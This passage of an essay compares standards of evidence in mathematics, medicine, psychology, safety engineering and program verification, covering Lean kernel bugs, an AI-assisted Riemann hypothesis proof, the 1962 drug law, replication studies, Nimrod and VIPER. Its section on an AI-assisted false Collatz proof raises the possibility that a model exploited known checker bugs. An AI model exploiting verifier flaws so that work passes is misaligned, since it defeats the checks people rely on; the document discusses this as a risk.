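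The kernel's rules come from type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in response to his own paradox. In type theory every object has a type, and the expression that defines Russell's contradictory set is ungrammatical. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional axioms about very large sets. A mathematician who accepts those axioms has no new reason to worry about Lean's logic.

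Lean can also list the axioms behind any theorem. Most of Mathlib needs no more than three, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. Mathematicians in the 1920s marked their uses of choice by hand, and Lean now does it automatically. Someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem, but no longer has to trust the proof's author.

### Errors in the kernel

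In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that if we start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd *n* with 3*n* + 1, we eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language.

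In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda, an independent checker, made that check, but the copy that examined the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The Lean team posted a fix an hour after the kernel bug was reported. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, because a false proof needed two different bugs to be accepted. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed by independent checkers and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had let through.

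The disagreement is partly about what the second checker is for. Two programs by different people are unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but a second checker gives much less protection against an author who is looking for weaknesses in both. This proof triggered both bugs, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the one in nanoda. So far the danger of deliberate exploitation seems mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

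Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by supervising Anthropic's Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem leads us to expect that such a proof will need a strong assumption. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, adds that Lean's official kernel checked the proof and that the compiler could still introduce errors. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, in a version called con-ron.

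### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can approve a proof of the wrong statement, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows 0. Lean also requires division to return a value for every pair of numbers, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. As a result, the claim that some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics, has a valid one-line proof in Lean that takes *x* = 0. Mathlib also assigns the sum 0 to a series of real numbers that doesn't converge, which makes 1 + 1 + 1 + … = 0 a theorem. These conventions are harmless to people who know them and add the condition they need, such as *x* ≠ 0.

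Mismatches also occur in research. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove, without restrictions, Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside the paper could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

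Even the statement of a theorem can be too long to check quickly. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Buzzard, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false. Proving that an AI system meets a safety specification would not give the same reassurance about the specification, because leaving out a requirement makes it easier to satisfy.

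### What the checks of the Riemann proof covered

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

> ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

At *s* = 2 this is the series that Euler summed to π²/6. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 he conjectured that every other number at which it is zero has real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to the value given by a known formula.

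Mathlib already contained this statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it sixteen months before anyone had a proof, so the people who later claimed to have met the specification were not those who wrote it. Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value even at 1, just as it assigns a value to 1/0, so the formal statement excludes that point.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, in 175,187 Lean files. Eight days earlier Buzzard had proposed four questions for code of this kind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November, but only for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude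 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), both by outside mathematicians, checked all five main theorems in the release. These include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help count the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the real hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory read Mathlib's definition | Correct, according to Lean and Mathlib communities |
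| The code is incomplete or broken | Dozens of people compiled all the files | No errors |
| The proof assumes something extra | Sutherland and Rubinstein listed the axioms behind all five theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The code proves some other statement | Two programs compared its theorems with a separate file that states them and uses only Mathlib | Exact match |
| Some step is invalid | Lean's kernel went through every file again | No rejections |
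| Lean's kernel has a bug | Nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and others checked the proof | All accepted it |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious. Sutherland first ran the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean. They gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A sound checker can leave a proof undecided in this way. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof in about three minutes.

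On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements. Rubinstein reported the next day that it compiled, used the same three axioms and passed six kernels in a five-hour run. The university's computers did not allow the usual isolation from the rest of the system, but Sutherland's isolated runs produced the same result. The short version rewrites the long one, so it is better evidence of a lot of padding in the original than of a second line of argument leading to the same conclusions.

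None of these checks shows why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge published no paper and said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and gave the length as 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about powers of primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright.

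*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

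### Whether correctness is enough

William Thurston made the best-known case for wanting more than correctness in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. His example was his own early work on foliations, a topic in geometry. He proved theorems so quickly that other people left the field, partly because they had heard it was nearly finished. In later work he put more effort into passing on his way of thinking.

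Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained in 1993 about the opposite problem, brilliant ideas without full proofs. They argued that such an idea can block a field, because nobody can safely build on it or get much credit for filling the gaps. One of their examples was a celebrated theorem of Thurston's, whose published proofs they considered incomplete.

In August 2026 Tao developed Thurston's point into a sequence of goals, in which each one repairs a fault in the one before:

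1. Solve as many open problems as possible. This rewards wrong solutions.
2. Also verify the solutions. This rewards proofs that nobody understands.
3. Also explain them clearly. Even a readable proof has no effect on its field if other mathematicians ignore it.
4. Also have the community digest and accept them.
5. Also work them into the standard theory, in the form that students will learn.

AI speeds up the first two steps far more than the last two, so Tao expects proofs to pile up between them. He proposes that mathematicians publish a result only if they can give an expert talk on it, and he would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), written when the Riemann proof came out, lists three new results in order of how well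 people had digested them, with the Riemann proof last.

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics takes a similar position in more practical terms. It appeared in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Tao quotes several of the declaration's 23 recommendations, which ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, supply formal proofs where feasible, and keep credit and responsibility with people. The declaration presents formal proofs as an aid to referees and does not suggest that the proofs could replace referees.

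In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could find a very complicated logical proof without first having ideas that others could share. On their account, a certified result without an intelligible proof is an answer but not yet a solution. They were writing about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and later applied the argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, seems to agree in part. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand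 the proof and broadly accept it.

Some people need only to know that the result is true, so "empty" is too strong. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime and proved that it never errs if the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true. Since November the test has no longer depended on that condition, whether or not anyone understands why. Many other theorems depend on a similar condition.

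Understanding a proof matters more to someone who wants to change or extend the result. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that colleagues can learn from a good paper which steps they could strengthen and which they could reuse elsewhere. Klowden and Tao add that a proof with a clear strategy is more robust, since readers can often repair a local mistake. An engineer with a formal proof about one version of an AI system would have to start again with the next version unless somebody knew why the first proof worked.

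### Why mathematicians usually agree

Even De Toffoli and Duede grant that a formal proof provides certainty. They disagree with the enthusiasts about the value of such proofs. Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct.

They can do so because critics can ask for more detail until each disputed step is a single use of a stated rule, as with Nelson's claim about the Peano axioms. This works even when people disagree about the axioms. Lebesgue rejected the axiom of choice but could still agree that a given theorem follows from it.

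Mathematicians rarely break a proof down completely, and when they can't agree on how to start, a dispute may last for years. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted some 500 pages meant to prove the *abc* conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that a step in the proof of Corollary 3.12 does not follow. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory. A Kyoto journal published the work in 2021, but most specialists elsewhere remained unconvinced. Neither side had broken the step down far enough to compel the other to accept the result.

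The Riemann proof came from an employee of Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, and no human had read it. But every step was already spelled out, so others could check the proof without trusting Anthropic. Sutherland put the exported proof online with instructions for checking it, and the check takes under four minutes on a large computer.

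## How medicine, psychology and safety engineering set their standards, 1948–2015

Doctors, psychologists and engineers can only observe some cases and decide whether they have seen enough. Streptomycin's effect on tuberculosis, for example, depends on what happens in patients' lungs. No set of axioms can settle that, so nobody can check the drug the way Sutherland checked the Riemann proof.

### The streptomycin trial

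In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council began testing streptomycin, a new antibiotic, on 107 patients with severe tuberculosis in both lungs. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill designed the trial. Fifty-five patients received the drug and bed rest, and 52 received bed rest alone, the normal treatment. The drug was so scarce that most British patients would have gone without it anyway. After six months, 4 of the 55 had died, compared with 14 of the 52.

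Each part of the design guarded against a particular mistake. Tuberculosis sometimes improves without treatment, so the trial needed a comparison group. X-rays showed considerable improvement in 28 of the patients on streptomycin but also in 4 of the others, and without that comparison doctors would have credited the drug with every improvement. Doctors who choose who gets a new drug may favour the patients most likely to survive, so Hill assigned treatments by random numbers in sealed envelopes. Specialists who hope that a drug works may see improvement that isn't there, so the people reading the X-rays did not know which patients had received it. Taylor & Francis credits Hill's streptomycin trials with introducing this last precaution, called masking or blinding.

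Even a fair comparison can favor a treatment by chance. If streptomycin had made no difference, a gap in deaths this large would have appeared in fewer than one in a hundred such trials. Statisticians call this probability a p-value, and many fields call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 5%.

The 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis supported a narrower conclusion than its first figures suggest. After five years, 32 of the 55 patients given the drug had died, compared with 35 of the 52 who were not given it. The early benefit had shrunk largely because the bacteria became resistant to the drug. Doctors later got much better results by combining streptomycin with other drugs.

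### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Nobody had to copy Hill's design. In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to file evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's drug regulator, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing if the agency did not object, and manufacturers routinely sent new drugs to doctors to "try them out" on patients.

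Thalidomide was already on sale abroad as a sedative when its American distributor applied to the FDA. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, was not satisfied with the safety data. According to Global Health NOW, she kept asking for more until late 1961, when it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects and the company withdrew. Thousands of children abroad were born with deformities. The FDA attributes 17 such births in the United States to the drug and reports that both houses of Congress unanimously passed a stricter law in October 1962.

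The new law's main addition was a requirement to show that drugs work, which was a little odd, because the problem with thalidomide was safety, and an official applying a safety rule had kept it off the American market. FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* traces the law largely to hearings held by Senator Estes Kefauver, so the disaster mostly helped pass a bill that had other origins. Requiring proof that a drug works does still bear on safety, because every drug carries some risk, and a patient who takes a useless one gets no benefit in return.

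The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* require "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. The experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from these investigations that the drug will do what its label claims. The law does not define "well-controlled". According to Taylor & Francis, Congress made clear that it meant at least control groups, random allocation and techniques to minimise bias, and by 1970 the FDA required companies to submit results from randomised trials.

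Other provisions deal with mistakes that a good trial cannot catch by itself:

- Regulators may require animal tests before human ones, so that volunteers don't discover a danger that rats could have revealed.
- The evidence must concern the use on the label, which stops a company from testing a drug on one disease and selling it for another.
- Companies must keep records of what happens to patients after approval, because some harms are too rare to show up in a trial.
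- Officials may copy and verify those records, which makes it harder to report only the good news.

The standard became binding because the law reversed what happened when evidence was missing. Before 1962, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing. Afterwards, a new drug needed government approval before sale, and officials had to refuse approval if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", even if nothing showed it to be dangerous. They could also withdraw approval when new evidence appeared, or suspend it immediately in an emergency. Companies could challenge these decisions in court.

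The new rule also applied to older drugs. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) records that government contractors spent the 1960s reviewing drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. By the FDA's count, thousands of products have since left the market or had their labels changed. The rule also delays patients' access to good drugs until trials are done, and officials probably get less blame for a slow approval than for another disaster like thalidomide.

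### The attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies

Psychologists also use control groups, random allocation and p-values, but they don't need an agency's permission to publish a finding. Journals decide what to publish, and they have strongly preferred significant results. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* cites surveys spanning five decades in which more than 90% of published studies supported their authors' hypothesis.

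Publishing only statistically significant results lets through many errors even if every researcher is honest. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and their studies are large enough to detect a real effect half the time. They will get 50 significant results from the true ideas and, at the 5% threshold, 45 from the 900 false ones. If journals print only these 95, nearly half of what they print is wrong. The error rate rises when researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data. With twenty independent ways to analyse an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

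For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Teams chose from small batches of articles, which limited their freedom to pick easy targets, and normally repeated the last experiment in the article they chose. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered those plans publicly before starting. Other analysts then reproduced every team's calculations.

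The project measured success in five ways:

- Of the 97 studies with a significant original result, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have done so.
- The average effect fell by half, from a correlation of 0.403 to 0.197.
- In 47% of cases the original effect lay within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the new data.
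- The teams themselves judged that 39% had replicated.
- When the project pooled old and new data, 68% of effects were significant. This is the most generous measure, because it counts original results that selective publication may have inflated.

Half of the effects in cognitive psychology were significant again when the studies were repeated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. Studies with stronger original evidence also replicated more often. Those with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated 63% of the time, while only 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04 did. The teams' expertise made little difference.

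### What the 36% means

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the replication project had made three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with quite high reproducibility. Their most concrete complaint was that many replications differed from the original studies. For example, one repeated a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans with Italian participants. They also found that replications succeeded about 60% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and about 15% when they had not.

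That comparison can be read in less damning ways. The psychologist who blogs as deevybee (2018) noted that the unendorsed group included cases where the original authors had never replied. Other authors may also have withheld endorsement because they already doubted their effect would replicate. Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, replied for the project that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions but did not yet warrant either.

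Part of the dispute was about the confidence-interval measure of replication success. Both sides relied on it, but it is a poor measure, and Lakens (2016) called it "basically impossible to interpret". A small, imprecise replication has a wide interval, so it can "succeed" by this measure even if it finds no effect.

The drop in average effect size is harder to dismiss. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) covers 26 later replications of online experiments, where differences in setting should matter less. The average effect was 45% of the original. It was about 70% in the 14 studies that replicated and about 3% in the other 12. So some published effects were probably exaggerated and others close to zero. These results don't establish a failure rate for psychology as a whole, and a replication can fail for reasons unrelated to the original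 study.

### Registering the analysis in advance

If researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data, readers can see whether they later switched to an analysis that gave a more favorable result. Journals can still reject dull results, however. A Registered Report addresses both problems. Referees review the plan before any data exist, and the journal promises to publish whatever the outcome, provided the authors follow the plan. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes a special issue of replications done this way, in which 10 of 13 failed to confirm the original finding. The editors had looked for well-known findings with uncertain support, so that rate is not typical.

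Registration can't fix a badly designed study, and a researcher who registers a plan can still ignore it. To find out, readers have to compare the plan with the paper, which few have time to do.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Trials and replications look for effects that happen often. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have to show that something almost never happens. Their best possible result is a long test with no failures, like the 1,000 prompts that an AI model answered without misbehaving in the earlier example. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for any number *n* of independent trials:

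1. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* that we can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.
2. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million people taking the drug would have 1,000 cases, which is why the 1962 law requires companies to keep reporting side effects.

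The same formula works for hours of operation. A common target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. To support the target by testing, 3/*n* must equal one billionth, so engineers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 342 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

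### What the engineers concluded in 1993

Two papers that year addressed whether software engineers could avoid this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined two popular shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

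The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for everybody, so programmers working separately still make mistakes in the same places. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to measure their rate directly, which takes as long as the original test.

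Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion, *t* hours of testing without failure give an even chance of another *t* hours without one. A developer's track record is weaker evidence than one might hope. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but in their view not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They thought formal proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though a proof applies only to a description of the system.

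Neither paper showed that software this reliable cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some telephone switches had reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year. That evidence came from running many switches for a long time, and no such record exists when someone has to decide whether to let the first aircraft of a new type fly.

Regulators had already found ways to work around the problem. The aviation industry's software standard set no numerical failure rate for software and relied on good engineering practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought gave far less assurance than was needed. The British nuclear approach seems more honest. Under its guidance, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to be safe even if the software failed that often.

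### Where safety cases came from

The safety case formally dates from 1965. It suits what Feakins and colleagues call goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets the aim and the operator must show how its particular plant meets it. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) shows how the method works today. A nuclear site's licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The operator must identify the hazards, show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and set out a trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". Take an emergency shutdown system:

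- **Claim:** the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.
- **Evidence:** engineers simulated 30,000 emergencies, and it worked every time.
- **Argument:** by the 3/*n* bound, this result supports the claim, provided that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, the tested software is the installed software, and the testers would have noticed a failure.

People tend to skip the argument. Without it, a reviewer can't tell what 30,000 successful tests show or which assumption to question.

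### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a hot-air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. In 2009 *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

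BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how much work remained. These hazards included the fire hazard from the duct. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft failed to read the reports carefully, signed off the work and later classed the duct hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of the reports. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for the second version of the case at more than £3 million.

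Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because more than half of it came from aircraft without the dangerous combination of equipment. The manufacturer had added one of the ducts involved in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should also have cast doubt on this belief.

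The document itself did some harm, because people who might have looked for hazards thought someone else had already done so. Haddon-Cave also found problems with "a significant proportion" of the ministry's other safety cases, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and have the ministry write them itself, but the ministry later rejected that idea, Feakins and colleagues note.

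### The four questions applied

| | Medicine (US, since 1962) | Psychology | Safety engineering (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people claim? | A drug is safe and works for the use on its label | An effect exists beyond the people tested | A system's risks are low enough in its stated use |
| What support does the field require? | Adequate and well-controlled trials | A significant result and, increasingly, a registered plan | An argument that links claims to tests and analysis |
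| Who checks it? | The FDA | Referees, and any laboratory that chooses to repeat the study | A regulator or, for the Nimrod, the ministry and its adviser |
| What happens when an accepted claim fails? | The FDA can withdraw approval | Researchers argue, and the paper often stays in print | An inquiry may follow, and engineers change the design |

In medicine and safety engineering, the company that wants approval usually produces the evidence. The 1962 law left this arrangement alone, but it let officials verify the company's records and kept its drug off the market until they were satisfied. The Nimrod was also subject to rules about evidence and had an official independent adviser, but the ministry that needed the aircraft in service was the one that accepted its safety case. Haddon-Cave recommended giving control of military airworthiness to an independent authority.

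Psychology has no regulator to reject weak claims, and one would be hard to justify because most findings harm nobody. Journals can still reject papers, and under Registered Reports they accept or reject a study before anyone knows the result, so finding a significant result doesn't make publication more likely.

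## From proved programs to proposals for provably safe AI, 1979–2026

When Littlewood and Strigini placed some hope in formal proof in 1993, computer scientists had been arguing for fourteen years about what it could do for real software. They used "program verification" to mean formally proving that a program meets its specification. Proposals for provably safe AI extend such proofs from what a program computes to what happens in the world when it runs, and most of the old objections apply to them too.

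### The attack of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". In their account, mathematicians come to believe a proof slowly. Its author explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it, which tends to expose mistakes. They expected nobody to do this for a proof about software. In their example, the proof for a 300-line program is 20,000 lines long.

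Their other objections don't depend on readers:

- What a customer wants is informal and a program is formal, so at some point a person has to translate one into the other, and no proof covers that step.
- Engineers revise the program in the light of the specification and the specification in the light of the program. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence than it looks.
- Real specifications are enormous. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates.
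- Real systems change all the time, and changing one line may mean starting the proof again.

They also doubted that a computer could take over the work. They argued that any large program is imperfect, so an automatic verifier would keep returning "NOT VERIFIED". If it returned "VERIFIED", they feared that engineers would stop building in safety margins. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already left out provisions for handling errors, reasoning that verified programs shouldn't produce any.

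Nobody had yet verified a working production system, which supported the paper's argument. One computing manager thanked the journal in a letter to the editor for explaining why managers shouldn't look for proofs of their programs. Lamport also wrote a *Letter to the Editor*, and in a later note on it he credits the paper with excellent observations but wrong conclusions. He thinks it compared sensible engineering without verification to a kind of verification that only naive enthusiasts wanted, though he admits there were quite a few such enthusiasts. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that the paper led to less funding for verification and discouraged students from entering the field. Forty years after the paper, Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about it in *A Polemical Overreach* but still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

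### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification was impossible in principle. One of his targets was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes both men, and Fetzer's reasoning comes to this:

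1. A proof can establish facts about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
2. A running program is part of a physical machine, and we know how physical things behave only from experience.
3. So no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They complained that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody in the field had made, that verification provides an absolute guarantee. Fetzer cited Hoare as a counterexample. He also denied calling verification useless, and said only that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it guarantees performance.

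Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, judges that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof lets us abandon testing altogether. Some people did hold that view. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in a draft reply to Fetzer that the field's goal was to eliminate the testing of programs on cases. Even so, McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, lists five ways a verified program can still go wrong, from a broken machine to a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted.

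Barwise answered that the gap Fetzer described exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer's theorems about a mathematical model of a bridge are true of the bridge to the extent that the model fits it. Computers are easier to model than most things because people build them to behave like their models, so the gap is usually small. That seems right for a program that only computes.

McCarthy distinguished two kinds of specification for a program that acts on the world. He imagined a program that tells aircraft when to land. One specification could require it to clear an aircraft only after the previous one has landed and left the runway. This concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and records, so someone can prove that the program meets it from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. Another specification could require the aircraft to land safely. McCarthy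 thought this could also be proved, but only within a mathematical theory of sensors, radios, the obedience of pilots and any aircraft that aren't using the system.

### VIPER, the chip sold as proved

During this argument, a British company was selling VIPER, a proved microprocessor that the Ministry of Defence had designed for uses in which a fault could kill people. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, recalls that it was received as a triumph for British computer science. Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, reports that a minister expected to see it in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s. An advertisement promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification.

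The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level specified what each instruction does to the memory and registers. The "major state" level broke an instruction into a sequence of events, the block level described units such as the one that does arithmetic, and the gate level was the circuit itself. A complete proof would have connected the top to the bottom. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reviewed the work for NASA and found something less:

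| Levels compared | Work done | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major state | Avra Cohn of Cambridge completed a formal proof, with over a million elementary steps | It covers the order of events but never looks inside the arithmetic unit |
| Top and block | Cohn derived what the block model does for each instruction | Nobody finished proving that this matches the top level |
| Block and gate | The designers simulated more than 6,000 patterns of inputs | Nobody proved that the patterns cover every case |

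The top-level specification also had gaps. It left out resetting the chip and what happens when the memory fails to respond, both of which matter for safety. It did not establish that the operation labeled addition adds signed numbers correctly. Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", though they admired the attempt.

Cohn had already objected to the advertising. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she explains that nobody can prove anything about a chip or an intention. A proof connects two descriptions, one meant to match what the designers wanted and the other what the factory made, and neither match can be proved. Her proofs turned up errors in the descriptions that the chips didn't have, such as a check for illegal instructions that looked at the previous instruction instead of the new one. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when she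 translated a diagram into logic. She went on to derive plausible results and discovered the mistake later, without any systematic check.

Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, relays a newspaper report that VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian maker of railway signals, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words used" and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. The lack of known failures isn't much evidence, since the manufacturer had no commercial orders. In 1991 an MP asked about the ministry's announcements and its dealings with Charter Technologies, the company licensed to sell the technology, but the minister had nothing to add (Hansard, *Viper microprocessor*). Charter did sue the ministry but went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what "proved"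 means.

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the affair as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of proof. I think that explains only part of it. VIPER fell short of the standard that Cohn and the designers had both accepted, a complete formal proof. The harder problem was that a buyer could not tell from the word "verified" which levels, behaviours and assumptions it covered.

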